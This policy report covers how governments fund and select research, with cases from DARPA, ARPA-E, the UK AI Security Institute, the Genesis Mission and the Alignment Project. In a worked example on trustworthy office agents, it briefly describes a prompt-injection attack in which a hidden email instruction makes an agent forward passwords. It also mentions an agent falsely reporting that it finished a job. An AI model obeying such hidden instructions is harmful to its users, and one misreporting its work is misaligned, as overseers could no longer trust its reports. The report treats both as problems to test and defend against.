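Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. According to Gaines, its announcement strongly emphasized AI and better ways for people to work with computers. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

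The planners chose the technical route at the start. The project's summary, *Aim of the Project*, describes a commitment to logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, from the fact that Aiko is Ken's mother and the rule that every mother is a parent, the computer derives that Aiko is Ken's parent. Each such step is a logical inference, and the engineers measured their machines in inferences per second.

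*The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993) reports that the machines reached 150 million inferences per second, within the planned range, and that the engineers built an excellent system for writing logic programs on parallel computers. But the applications never got beyond demonstrations. Feigenbaum attributes the computer manufacturers' disappointment to this and to the project's reliance on Prolog, a programming language outside the mainstream.

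Ehud Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had believed in the approach, was more generous. He thought the project had reached its technical goals and raised Japan's standing, but admitted that it had not shown logic programming to be better than the alternatives, as its supporters had hoped it would. The engineers had little time left for applications after finishing the hardware and software. He thought the bigger problem was that they had developed those applications in an artificial setting, without the people who would need them.

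Others deny that the project failed. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that its main purpose was basic research for the benefit of the world, and that it succeeded. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, agree that it helped knowledge to spread but doubt that it is a model for later projects. The claim that its main purpose was basic research is hard to reconcile with the goal Shapiro remembered from the early 1980s, to build systems suited to the major computer applications of the next decade. If the ministry and the manufacturers had agreed on a test in 1982, such as a target number of customers using the machines by 1992, there would have been less disagreement about whether the project succeeded.

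### What to measure and how far ahead to aim

The Fifth Generation project supports Mazzucato's advice to set the goal and leave several routes to it open. Its measure counted logical inferences, so a high score could not show that customers would be better off with logic programming than with an ordinary computer. HACMS is an exception, since DARPA committed itself to formal methods before the programme began. But DARPA tested those methods by whether attackers could get in, and it could have given the same test to a drone that engineers had secured in some other way. A director who has good reason to back one method should still choose a test that a rival method could also pass.

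DARPA also had evidence for its choice. It funded HACMS partly because researchers had already produced seL4 and a verified compiler (a compiler turns source code into machine instructions).

A single target number is easy to explain to a minister, and sometimes one is enough. GRIDS could concentrate on cost because weight hardly matters for a battery that sits beside a power station. BEEST had to consider weight as well, because a cheap lead-acid battery is too heavy to give a car a useful range. Most safety goals also need more than one measure, since it is easy to make a system safe by making it useless. DARPA guarded against that in HACMS by checking that the vehicles still worked. In Explainable AI, the teams had to measure their models' accuracy as well as the effect of their explanations, because the easiest models to explain are often the least accurate.

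However, each extra measure makes the result harder to judge. If a new system scores better on three measures and worse on two, someone has to decide whether that counts as progress. It is usually better to choose one main measure and set a minimum for the others. A team then knows what to improve and how far the other scores may fall.

How far off to set a goal depends on how fast the field is moving. ARPA-E told applicants that their ideas could be risky but had to be feasible, and BEEST sought to cut costs to between about a third and a fifth of the current level. HACMS lasted four and a half years, with a test every 18 months, and its helicopter flew 18 months earlier than planned. The Fifth Generation planners set a ten-year goal and scheduled a prototype for the end, so they learned very late that customers were not interested. Ten-year goals such as the Genesis Mission's, which is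 to double the productivity of American science, need nearer targets so that such problems are found sooner.

AI can change a great deal in four years, but a goal stated as an outcome is likely to outlast the technology that a director had in mind. DARPA planned its Explainable AI programme in 2016, before anyone had built a chatbot on a large language model, and many of the programme's teams worked on images, video and simulated vehicles. Some of their techniques may be of little use for today's models, but whether a user can predict what a system will do is still a good test.

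### How a target can be met and its purpose missed

Once funding depends on a target, people have a reason to improve their score in ways that don't serve the original purpose, a problem known as Goodhart's law. This can happen without dishonesty, as it did with the Japanese engineers, who built machines of the planned speed.

Mathematical proof does not remove the problem, because a proof covers only what someone has written down. Fisher and colleagues recount that in 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, including some in CompCert, the verified compiler that had encouraged DARPA. "Proved correct" had sounded like a claim about the whole program, but CompCert's bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its assumptions about the hardware. The proof was still worth having, because in six years of computer time the verified part showed none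 of the errors that Regehr's team had found in every other compiler.

Suppose a government wants people to use AI advice safely and sets a target for trust, measured by how often they follow the advice. An assistant gives 100 recommendations on yes-or-no questions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. At first, users follow 72 of the right ones and eight of the wrong ones. They reject the other 12 wrong ones, so 84 of their 100 decisions are correct.

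The developers then add fluent, confident explanations, and users follow 76 of the right recommendations and 18 of the wrong ones. Users now follow 94 per cent of the advice, up from 80 per cent, so the programme has met its target, but they make only 78 correct decisions. The numbers are invented, but DARPA wrote "appropriately trust" into its goal because of this danger. Turek reports that users trusted a system significantly more when they could give it advice as well as receive explanations, which is good news only if the system deserved the extra trust.

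A director can catch this kind of failure by occasionally measuring the purpose directly, even if doing so every month is too expensive. In this example, the director would count correct decisions, especially in cases where the AI was wrong.

### A worked example: trustworthy AI agents

Suppose a minister asks for a programme to "make AI agents trustworthy". An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending messages or editing files. The programme's director could begin with one well-known weakness. An agent that reads an email may obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in it, such as to forward the user's passwords.

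The table turns this into a target. It is an illustration, and all the figures in it are invented.

| Part of the target | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Task | An office agent reads a user's email and files and carries out the user's requests |
| Harm to prevent | The agent obeys an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email or file |
| Baseline | The attackers' best method works in 400 of 1,000 attempts, and the agent completes 80 per cent of ordinary requests |
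| Threshold | None of the attackers' ten best methods works in more than four of 1,000 attempts, and the agent completes at least 78 per cent of ordinary requests |
| Adversarial test | An independent team attacks the agent for six weeks with full access to its code and model |
| Date | 36 months after the start, with a full trial at 18 months |

The threshold applies to each method separately because an average could hide a serious weakness. If one of 100 methods worked every time and the other 99 never worked, the average success rate would be only 1 per cent, but any criminal who knew the successful method could take over the agent at will. The limit of four successes in 1,000 attempts makes it unlikely that an agent would pass by luck. If a method worked 1 per cent of the time and the attempts were independent, the agent would have only about a 3 per cent chance of passing the test for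 that method.

The minimum for ordinary requests stops a team from winning with an agent that refuses to open email. The attackers are independent because a team that knew the attacks in advance could train its agent to resist only those. For the same reason, the evaluators should run the final attempts on emails and files that the developers have never seen. The attackers should also use the best tools available, including other AI models, since real criminals will.

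At 18 and 36 months, the evaluators should give the same test to the best agent on the market as a comparison, like the conventional system in DARPA's experiments. If that agent also passes, companies may have solved the problem without the programme, and the director should set a harder target or spend the money elsewhere.

An agent could pass all of these tests and still tell its user that it had finished a job when it had not. The director would need a separate test for that kind of dishonesty. Until one exists, the minister should announce a programme for "agents that resist hidden instructions" rather than "trustworthy AI", because the first name is more accurate.

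## Choosing how to pay and who shares the cost

The director of the office-agent programme in the example above has a test and a date, but she still has to decide how to pay for the work. She could give grants to ten teams, or promise a prize to any team whose agent passes. The government could also hire researchers and do the work itself, or give outside researchers free supercomputer time and leave them to raise the rest of their funding.

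| Instrument | Who pays if the work fails | Who can take part | How fast the money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and flexible contracts | The government, unless the contract pays only for results | Universities, laboratories and companies that can write a good proposal | Several months from the call to the first payment |
| Prizes | Mostly the competitors | Anyone who can afford to work unpaid until the contest ends | Quick to announce, but most of the money waits for the result |
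| A government laboratory | The government | The people it hires | Slow to set up, then quick, because staff can change tasks within days |
| Public computing power | The government for the machines, the users for their own time | Researchers who already have staff and a project | Years to build a supercomputer, weeks to share out time on it |

### Grants and flexible contracts

A grant pays a team's costs whether or not the idea works, so a university can take part without savings of its own, and researchers can try ideas that will probably fail. The government carries nearly all the financial risk.

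A contract can shift some of that risk. Suppose the director pays £1 million when an agent resists half the attacks and another £2 million when it passes the full test. A team that spends £1.5 million on the first milestone is £500,000 out of pocket until it reaches the second. Teams that foresee this will ask for more money or easier milestones, so the arrangement works best when both sides can roughly estimate the cost of the work, which they usually can't do in early-stage research.

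DARPA and some other US agencies can also sign agreements called "other transactions", which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The two sides can negotiate who owns an invention, and a start-up can join without first changing its accounting to meet government standards. This is useful in AI, where many of the people a programme needs work for companies that have never sold anything to a government. But taxpayers lose some protection, because the ordinary rules exist partly to let auditors see what a supplier's work costs.

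### A prize for finding and repairing software flaws

A prize needs a test that everyone accepts in advance, and such tests are possible in computer security. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to find and repair software flaws, ran from August 2023 to August 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked without human help on about 54 million lines of open-source code in which the organisers had planted flaws. A system scored points for proving that a flaw existed, and more points for a repair that removed the flaw and left the program working.

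DARPA reported that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws, or more than three-quarters, and repaired 43. The share found at the semi-final a year earlier was 37 per cent. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 repairs for those. The average cost was about $152 per task, which is very little by the standards of professional security work. But that figure covers only running the finished systems, not the two years the teams spent building them.

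The challenge paid out $29.5 million, about 70 per cent of it before the final. DARPA gave seven small businesses $1 million each so that they could afford to enter, then gave each of the seven finalists $2 million. The remaining $8.5 million went to the top three teams in the final, which won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA had good reason to pay teams early, because a small company cannot pay engineers for two years on the chance of winning, and a contest without such payments would have favoured large firms.

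Four of the seven finalists published their systems as open-source software on the day of the result, and DARPA said the others would follow. It offered another $1.4 million to teams that put their tools to work on software used in critical infrastructure. Free publication removes one obstacle to using the tools, but the people who maintain open-source programs, many of them volunteers, still have to check every proposed repair. The number of repairs they accept over the next few years would be a better measure of the prize's value than the result of the final.

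In October 2026 the British government announced a smaller prize, worth £15 million, for AI that "fixes people's common problems", with the first award going to work on health (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The prize has a theme but still needs a test for deciding who wins. Without one, judges will have to choose the entry they like best, and the prize will resemble a grant paid after the work is done.

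### A government laboratory: the AI Security Institute

Some work is hard to award by competition. A company that lets outsiders test an unreleased model wants to know exactly who they are, and a test of whether the model could help someone make a weapon may draw on secret information. The UK does this work in its AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million. By 2025 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies and universities. In a Bloomberg report, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the latest models.

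AISI's budget is small compared with those of the companies it studies. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), its American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which puts AISI's at around $80 million (£60 million). That is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's operating expenses last year, which were more than $12 billion according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. AISI could not train its own frontier model and has to study models built by others.

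Companies voluntarily let AISI test their models before release. In late 2024, for example, AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An in-house team suits this work because it can start as soon as a company offers a model, without waiting for a call for proposals, and its staff have nothing to sell. But AISI has no legal power to require access, so a company that dislikes its findings can offer less time or a more restricted version of its next model.

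The American centre has had other problems. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, but critics fear that officials could soften or withhold findings to please the industry.

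A grant-holder at a university has some protection against this, because a minister cannot easily tell a professor what to publish. Staff in a government laboratory have less protection. The British government seems to have recognised this problem, and is setting up its new biosecurity laboratory as an independent non-profit organisation.

### Public computing power

The fourth instrument is equipment. Many academic researchers cannot afford to run the AI experiments they have in mind, and a government can buy computers and let them use the machines for free. Tomás (2025), in *UK boosts AI ambitions with $1.3B investment*, reports that the UK planned to spend about £1 billion on research computing by 2030 and to expand public capacity at least twentyfold. The UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has about 5,500 Nvidia chips, which would provide about 48 million chip-hours a year if they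 ran day and night. That is a little under half of what the governments behind the EFAI laboratory are considering.

Researchers and small companies can apply to use the machines. In November 2025 the government also began the process of spending up to £250 million on more free computing for British researchers and start-ups, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*. The government takes the risk that the chips will sit idle or go out of date, and users risk only their time.

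Of the four instruments, computing power gives a director the least control. She can decide whose application to accept, but she has much less say over the work than she would under a contract with milestones. Researchers also need other funding, since a doctoral student with a million free chip-hours still needs a salary. Public computing also does not give safety researchers access to the most capable models, which belong to companies that do not release them. A team with time on Isambard-AI can examine a model's internals only if the developer has published the model.

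For the office-agent programme, a mixture of funding methods would probably work best. Grants could support several teams for the first 18 months, when nobody knows which approach will succeed. The director could then offer a prize for passing the test at 36 months, which would also attract companies that never applied for a grant. The government should employ or contract the independent attackers. Free computing would help the university teams most.

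### The Genesis Mission

The US government's Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, combines several instruments. The Department of Energy built its shared platform, which gives researchers access to data, supercomputers and AI tools. The work is mainly on capabilities, although the models it improves are mostly for scientists.

The Department of Energy (2026) aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, which would require growth of about 7 per cent a year. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the aim as doubling the country's research output. These goals are different, because a country could double its output by doubling its spending without any change in productivity. Neither announcement gives a starting value or a way to measure progress, so the government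 could argue for either version in 2035.

In February 2026 the Department of Energy released a list of 26 national challenges and invited applications for the $293 million that Eesley reported. On 22 July it chose 278 projects, according to its announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. Although companies lead few projects, 157 of them take part, more than the number of universities. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

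The department selected the teams eight months after the order, which is quick for a government, but the teams did not yet have their money. The department still had to negotiate each award and said it could withdraw a selection for any reason.

On the same day, the White House announced "more than $5 billion" in federal commitments. Skinner (2026), writing for SSTI, an American organisation that follows technology policy, says that the 278 projects will share up to $5 billion. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the White House attributes the sum to more than 15 federal agencies, which will contribute research awards, funding offers, datasets and facilities. The Department of Energy published no total for its 278 awards, but they would average about $1 million each if they share the $293 million in the original call, compared with $18 million if they shared $5 billion.

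Skinner also lists what two other agencies announced, which helps to show what the total may contain.

| Announcement | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy call | $293 million | Awards to teams working on the challenges |
| National Science Foundation | $583 million | $400 million over four years for 20 automated laboratories, $83 million for data centres and services, and a $100 million call for AI datasets |
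| Department of War | More than $1.5 billion | Over $200 million in the 2026 budget year and over $1.3 billion in 2027 |
| All federal agencies | More than $5 billion | The White House total, which probably includes the sums above |
| Companies and other partners | More than $800 million | Computing credits, model access, cloud services, expertise and some cash |

The three agencies' figures add up to about $2.4 billion. The White House did not account for the rest or separate new money from old, so nobody can tell from the announcements how much of the $5 billion is additional. Some of the agencies' contributions already existed. The Department of Veterans Affairs will use health records and genetic data from its Million Veteran Program, and the Department of the Interior will bring together data it is already collecting. The White House also says that much of the data and computing power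 the mission needs "already exist" in the national laboratories and elsewhere in government.

Even the new calls may fund things the agencies would have funded under another name. The Department of War's largest sum was for a budget year that had not begun. If Congress had accepted the proposal to cut the National Science Foundation's budget to $4 billion, the foundation would have lost, in one year, about eight times what it announced for Genesis. The best check is to compare each agency's total research budget before and after the mission began, because agencies can relabel spending more easily than they can disguise the total.

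Reusing old budgets can be worthwhile. Hospitals and laboratories spent heavily to collect much of this data, and linking it to a supercomputer might produce more science than a new grant would. But counting old budgets as new spending makes people think the government has made a larger effort than it has.

The partners' $800 million presents a similar difficulty because the Department of Energy does not say how much of it is cash. The consortium includes 41 companies, non-profit organisations and charities, and the department says that their commitments include some direct funding.

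None of the announced money is identifiably for AI safety. The White House lists 18 challenges, from childhood cancer to the design of nuclear weapon components, and none aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Early detection of biological threats comes closest. The Department of War's Digital Biosecurity Forge, a supercomputing project with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, starts at $30 million and should grow to $150 million in 2027. This report doesn't count it as safety funding, because its purpose is to use AI against disease and biological weapons. Even if all that money counted, it would be less than 4 per cent of the $5 billion. Some of the 278 teams will no doubt work on making their models reliable, but only as a by-product of needing models that don't invent results.

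### The UK security package of October 2026

The British government announced a much smaller package on 24 October 2026, and most of it was for security. The Treasury's list comes to about £620 million, of which roughly two-thirds is for defending the country against AI-enabled and other threats:

- £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and for vaccines and treatments against priority pathogens
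- £120 million more for AISI
- £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure and businesses
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents in the country's cyber defences and includes a £25 million fund for British companies.

The Budget on 28 October confirmed the money for AISI and biosecurity. It also added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association, techUK, puts the final AI package at more than £700 million. The rest goes mainly to British AI companies, local projects and research on jobs, and includes a scheme through which the government buys new technology from small firms.

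The new money for AISI is about twice its current annual budget, but HM Treasury did not say how many years it would cover. Spread over two years, it would double AISI's annual budget, while over five years it would add about 40 per cent. This money makes up about a sixth of the final package and is the only large item clearly for safety research. The cyber and biological programmes mostly protect people from attackers, some of whom will use AI. Governments have good reasons to fund that protection, but it will not make AI models less likely to deceive their users.

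The AI Biosecurity Lab illustrates the difference between using AI to counter threats and researching how to make AI itself safe. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will begin by using AI to detect new biological threats early and to develop vaccines and treatments faster. Its wider remit includes biological risks that AI makes worse, so it may later research AI safety too, such as which kinds of biological advice a model should refuse to give.

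The Cabinet Office wants the laboratory to attract people from industry and work at the speed of a company. But Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that when the laboratory was announced, the government had not named a director, site or start date, or said how many years the £100 million would cover. New public laboratories are usually slow to start, whereas a director funding research through grants could have put out a call in the same week.

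### What companies contribute, and what it is worth

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million between them, twice what the government is paying. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, plus access and technical support. Google DeepMind scientists will join research projects, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will share its AI models for biology.

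Access is the strongest argument for accepting support from developers. Developers train their public models to refuse many questions about dangerous pathogens, but a scientist designing a vaccine may need to ask those questions. A government needs the developer's agreement to use an unrestricted model, and a developer that is already a partner is more likely to give it. The companies' engineers also know things about their models that outside researchers could not easily find out.

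The other attraction is scale. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that NVIDIA promised Britain computing worth $50 million a year for five years. The yearly amount is more than half of AISI's annual budget as the Associated Press describes it. NVIDIA says most of the computing will go to the wider community of British AI safety and security researchers, with a part for groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. University teams that could not have won a grant of that size may get to use the computing for their experiments.

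Companies also fund safety programmes run by others. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic are among the backers of the Alignment Project.

But a credit is worth less than its face value. It lets someone use a product without paying the list price, which is higher than the company's own cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a company charges three times what it costs to run its model. If the laboratory used all of a £100 million credit, the company would spend about £33 million. If the credit expired with 40 per cent of it unused, the company would spend £20 million. If prices fall, though, the same credit buys the laboratory more work later. Either way, the Cabinet Office should not have added the credits to the public money and described the laboratory as backed by "up to £300mn". A more accurate description would be £100 million in cash, plus the use of models that two companies would otherwise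 sell for up to £200 million.

The laboratory also cannot use credits to pay a biologist, rent a building or buy a freezer. If it spent its £100 million over five years, it could employ 100 people at a full cost of £200,000 each a year, including space and equipment. To use all the credits in the same period, each person would need to use £400,000 worth a year. A team that runs AI agents day and night might use that much. In vaccine research, however, people have to test the model's suggestions on cells, then on animals and people, and the laboratory is likely to run short of money for those tests long before it runs short of credits.

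This imbalance may influence the research more than any demand from a company would. When model use is free and laboratory work is expensive, scientists will tend to choose questions that a model can answer, even if everyone acts in good faith. For example, better ventilation in hospitals might prevent more infections than a new method of designing proteins, but free model use does not pay for ventilation.

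Dependence on one company is a related problem. A team that builds its methods around a company's model has to start again if the company withdraws the model or changes its terms, and other scientists may be unable to repeat the work. The biosecurity laboratory is better protected than most because it has several suppliers. The Nvidia donation is more restrictive. It will reach researchers through Nvidia's British cloud partners, so it also brings business to firms that buy Nvidia's chips and gets researchers used to using them. The amount of computing researchers get depends on the hourly price as well as the donation's dollar value. At $2 per chip-hour, $50 million would buy 25 million chip-hours, but at $4 it would buy half as many.

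Direct influence over the research questions is harder to show. Reid reports that Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and publicly praised the new laboratory, used to be the British prime minister's AI adviser. This shows how few people make these decisions, but not that Anthropic chose what the laboratory will study. A government that refused to deal with anyone from the industry would also have few experts to ask.

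Companies also lobby for bigger public safety bodies. techUK asked for more money for AISI before the Budget, and OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. This may be because honest developers gain when a trusted outsider confirms that their models are safe, or because companies prefer a well-funded tester without legal powers to a regulator that has them. Both explanations are probably true, and the money is useful whatever the motive.

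The risk depends mostly on whether the public body has to judge its donor. A laboratory that uses OpenAI's model to look for vaccines can report a failure without embarrassing OpenAI much. If the same laboratory has to say whether the model could help a terrorist make a virus, it will be judging a company that provides much of its resources. The government has promised the laboratory a scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and charities, but it has not said who will decide questions like this.

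A government can reduce the risk by agreeing terms before it accepts a contribution. The agreement should fix how long access will last and let the laboratory publish its findings without the company's approval. The laboratory also needs enough cash to buy a rival's product if a donor withdraws. AISI should follow a stricter rule. It needs the companies' models to test, but it should pay for its own staff and computing, because readers will put little trust in its reports if they suspect that it depends on those companies to stay open.

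## Selecting the projects

After the director of the office-agent programme has settled the form of funding, she has to choose which projects to fund. Agencies usually choose in stages, so that researchers with little chance of success don't spend weeks writing a full proposal.

### From the call to the decision

Goldstein and Kearney describe how ARPA-E selects projects. The agency publishes a call that sets out technical targets, and applicants reply with a concept paper, a short summary of their idea. Outside experts from universities, industry and government read the papers, and the agency then encourages some applicants to write a full proposal with milestones, a timetable and a budget.

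A second group of outside experts scores each full proposal from 1 to 5 on likely impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. In most calls the first three counted for 30 per cent each and the management plan for 10 per cent. Applicants can then send a brief reply, which helps when a reviewer has misunderstood something. The programme director reads everything and recommends proposals to the head of the agency, who nearly always agrees.

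In the last step of traditional peer review, by contrast, the agency ranks the proposals by score and funds them from the top down until the money runs out.

### Peer review or a director's judgement

The main argument for ranking is that it makes favouritism harder. An official cannot easily fund a friend's project, or one that a minister likes, if three outside reviewers have scored it badly. Reviewers are less good at predicting which projects will succeed. Goldstein and Kearney cite a study of nearly 30 years of NIH grants in which proposals with better scores led to more papers and citations. Other researchers reanalysed the same data and found that scores predicted results only among the very best-rated proposals.

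Reviewers also tend to mark down novel ideas, and averaging their scores makes this worse. A proposal that one reviewer loves and another hates will usually lose to one that every reviewer finds acceptable. This is a serious problem for a mission agency, which has to back some long shots.

A director can also see all the proposals together, while half of ARPA-E's reviewers wrote six reviews or fewer. The BEEST battery programme funded work on new anodes (the negative side of a battery), new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. A director who already has three good anode projects may sensibly choose a lower-scoring design of another kind over a fourth. A reviewer who had read only the anode proposals could not make that choice. But a director with a blind spot can spoil a whole programme, and outside scores are one of the few checks on her.

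### How ARPA-E's directors used their freedom

ARPA-E collects outside scores for every full proposal but lets its directors ignore them. Goldstein and Kearney could therefore compare the projects that directors chose with those that ranked highest by score. They studied 1,216 full proposals submitted to 33 programmes between 2009 and 2015, excluding calls open to any energy technology because several directors shared those decisions. Directors chose 31 per cent of the proposals.

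For each programme, Goldstein and Kearney ranked the proposals by average score and set a cut-off at the number the director had funded. In their BEEST data, the director chose nine of 74 proposals, so the cut-off was the ninth-highest score. They call a project "promoted" if the director funded it even though it scored below the cut-off.

Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 per cent came from below the line. Ranking proposals by their lowest score gives 52 per cent, and ranking them by their highest gives 47 per cent. If directors had ignored the scores, the share would have been about 69 per cent, the same as the rejection rate. Directors therefore paid some attention to the scores, but not much.

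Directors also tended to favour proposals that divided the reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that, of two proposals in the same programme with an average score of 3, one with scores of 4, 3 and 2 was about 14 percentage points more likely to be funded than one with scores of 3, 3 and 3. Directors seem to have looked for a champion, meaning at least one reviewer who rated the proposal highly, and not to have been put off by a low score from someone else. The estimate for disagreement is shaky, because it was no longer statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews. The preference for a champion became stronger in the same test.

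Scores for impact and technical merit predicted which proposals directors chose, while scores for qualifications and management hardly did. Directors apparently gave more weight to ideas than to CVs. They also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", even among proposals with the same average score. This last finding deserves some caution because Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words and reviewers used "creative" in only 2 per cent of reviews.

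### What happened to the low-scoring projects

Goldstein and Kearney then checked whether each finished project had produced a publication, a patent application or a sign of commercial interest, such as private investment or a new company. Three-quarters had at least one, and 8 per cent had all three. Projects from below the line did about as well as the others. The exception was projects with a low minimum score, which were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

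Projects with low average scores were 3 percentage points more likely than the rest to lead to a patent application, but with so few projects the true difference could be anywhere from about 20 points worse to 25 points better. The study rules out a shortfall much larger than that among the low-scoring projects, but it can't show that they were as good as the rest.

The study also cannot show that directors chose better than a ranking would have, because nobody tracked the proposals they rejected. Some of the high-scoring ideas that directors turned down may have become excellent projects with other funding. ARPA-E aims to transform the energy system, which takes decades, but the oldest projects in the data started only six years before the study ended. An agency that takes risks expects most of its return from a few projects, and an average over the first few years gives little information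 about those. Kearney also invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies, as disclosed in the paper.

An agency could learn more by experimenting. The Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* suggests giving officials more freedom to overrule reviewers and funding some proposals that have both high and low ratings, as a test. The office-agent director could spend most of her budget on her own choices and the rest on a few high-scoring proposals she would have rejected. If those did better than her own choices, she would have a reason to trust the reviewers more next time. A firm answer would take several programmes, but agencies have been choosing projects for decades without collecting even this much evidence.

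### How tightly to write the call

The call for proposals affects selection because it determines who applies and what they propose. The best evidence on how specific a call should be comes from the US Air Force, which gives small research awards to small companies. Traditionally, it asked for particular products, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018, it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

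*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of competition. In both, evaluators scored the proposals independently, and the budget determined how many of the top-scoring ones won. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares companies that only just won with companies that only just lost. Such companies are much alike, so the award is the likely reason for any later difference between them. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before. The study followed them until early 2023.

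| Later result | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a prescribed award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the scheme | Up 11 percentage points | No clear effect |
| Venture capital investment | Up 12 points | No clear effect |
| Patent | Up 9 points | No gain, possibly a small loss |
| Highly original patent | Up 7 points | No clear effect |
| Another award from the same scheme | No clear effect | More likely, on weak evidence |

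These effects are large. The 11-point change compares with an average of about 17 per cent of companies later winning a defence contract outside the scheme. Open awards were also smaller, at about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with $150,000 for nine months on a prescribed topic. However, the margins of error are wide, and Rathje worked for the Air Force.

The success of open competitions does not seem to be due only to their attracting better companies. They did attract younger ones, including Anduril, a start-up that later won defence contracts worth more than $750 million. But among 507 companies that had applied for prescribed topics before trying an open one, Howell and colleagues found that winning an open award still raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Winners of prescribed competitions also patented more when the topic was looser, which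 Howell and colleagues judged by how much the proposals differed from one another.

In 2022 Congress told every part of the Defense Department with such a scheme to hold open competitions. A funder of AI safety research should be slower to adopt them. Howell and colleagues think open awards worked partly because a company could show investors that a very large customer was interested. A safety funder rarely buys what it pays people to invent, so its award gives investors less evidence of demand. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the study, suggests that open calls may suit technologies with a strong civilian industry and low barriers to entry. Software for monitoring AI agents fits that description fairly well, but research on how to supervise a system more capable than people does not.

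The Air Force also compared two extremes, calls that named the product and calls that named nothing. BEEST, with its numerical targets, fell between the two. The findings support giving applicants more freedom over the method, but not dropping the goal. The office-agent director should publish her test for hidden instructions and let applicants decide how to pass it. If her call asked for "a filter that removes suspicious emails", she would get proposals for filters and miss the team that wanted to train the agent differently.

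### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is an example of an open call in AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* introduced it on 30 July 2025 as a fund of more than £15 million, a large sum for the field. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

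*Our priority research areas*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out the call's two very broad questions: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous when it attempts to, and how to design systems that don't make such attempts. AISI then broke these down into questions for each discipline, so that a mathematician or an economist could see how to contribute, and said it would welcome other ideas.

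The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited full proposals for 101 of the applications, and 60 projects received grants.

| Stage | Applications | Share that went through |
|---|---|---|
| Short proposal | More than 800 | About 13 per cent |
| Full proposal | 101 | 59 per cent |
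| Grant | 60 | 7.5 per cent of all applications, at most |

Most of the selection therefore happened at the first stage. Under the rules in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI's "research sponsors" judged the short proposals. They then spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants with their plans and budgets. The timetable in AISI's *How to apply* allowed one week between the deadline and the first results, though staff could start sooner on early applications. It is hard to read 800 unfamiliar ideas fairly in that time, and reviewers probably judge the strangest ones least fairly.

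A separate panel reviewed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. AISI kept sponsors off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias", since people who have spent weeks improving a proposal will want it to win. ARPA-E, by contrast, lets the person who believes in a project choose it. AISI's arrangement is fairer to applicants whose sponsor was less persuasive, but it excludes the person who knows the proposal best from the panel.

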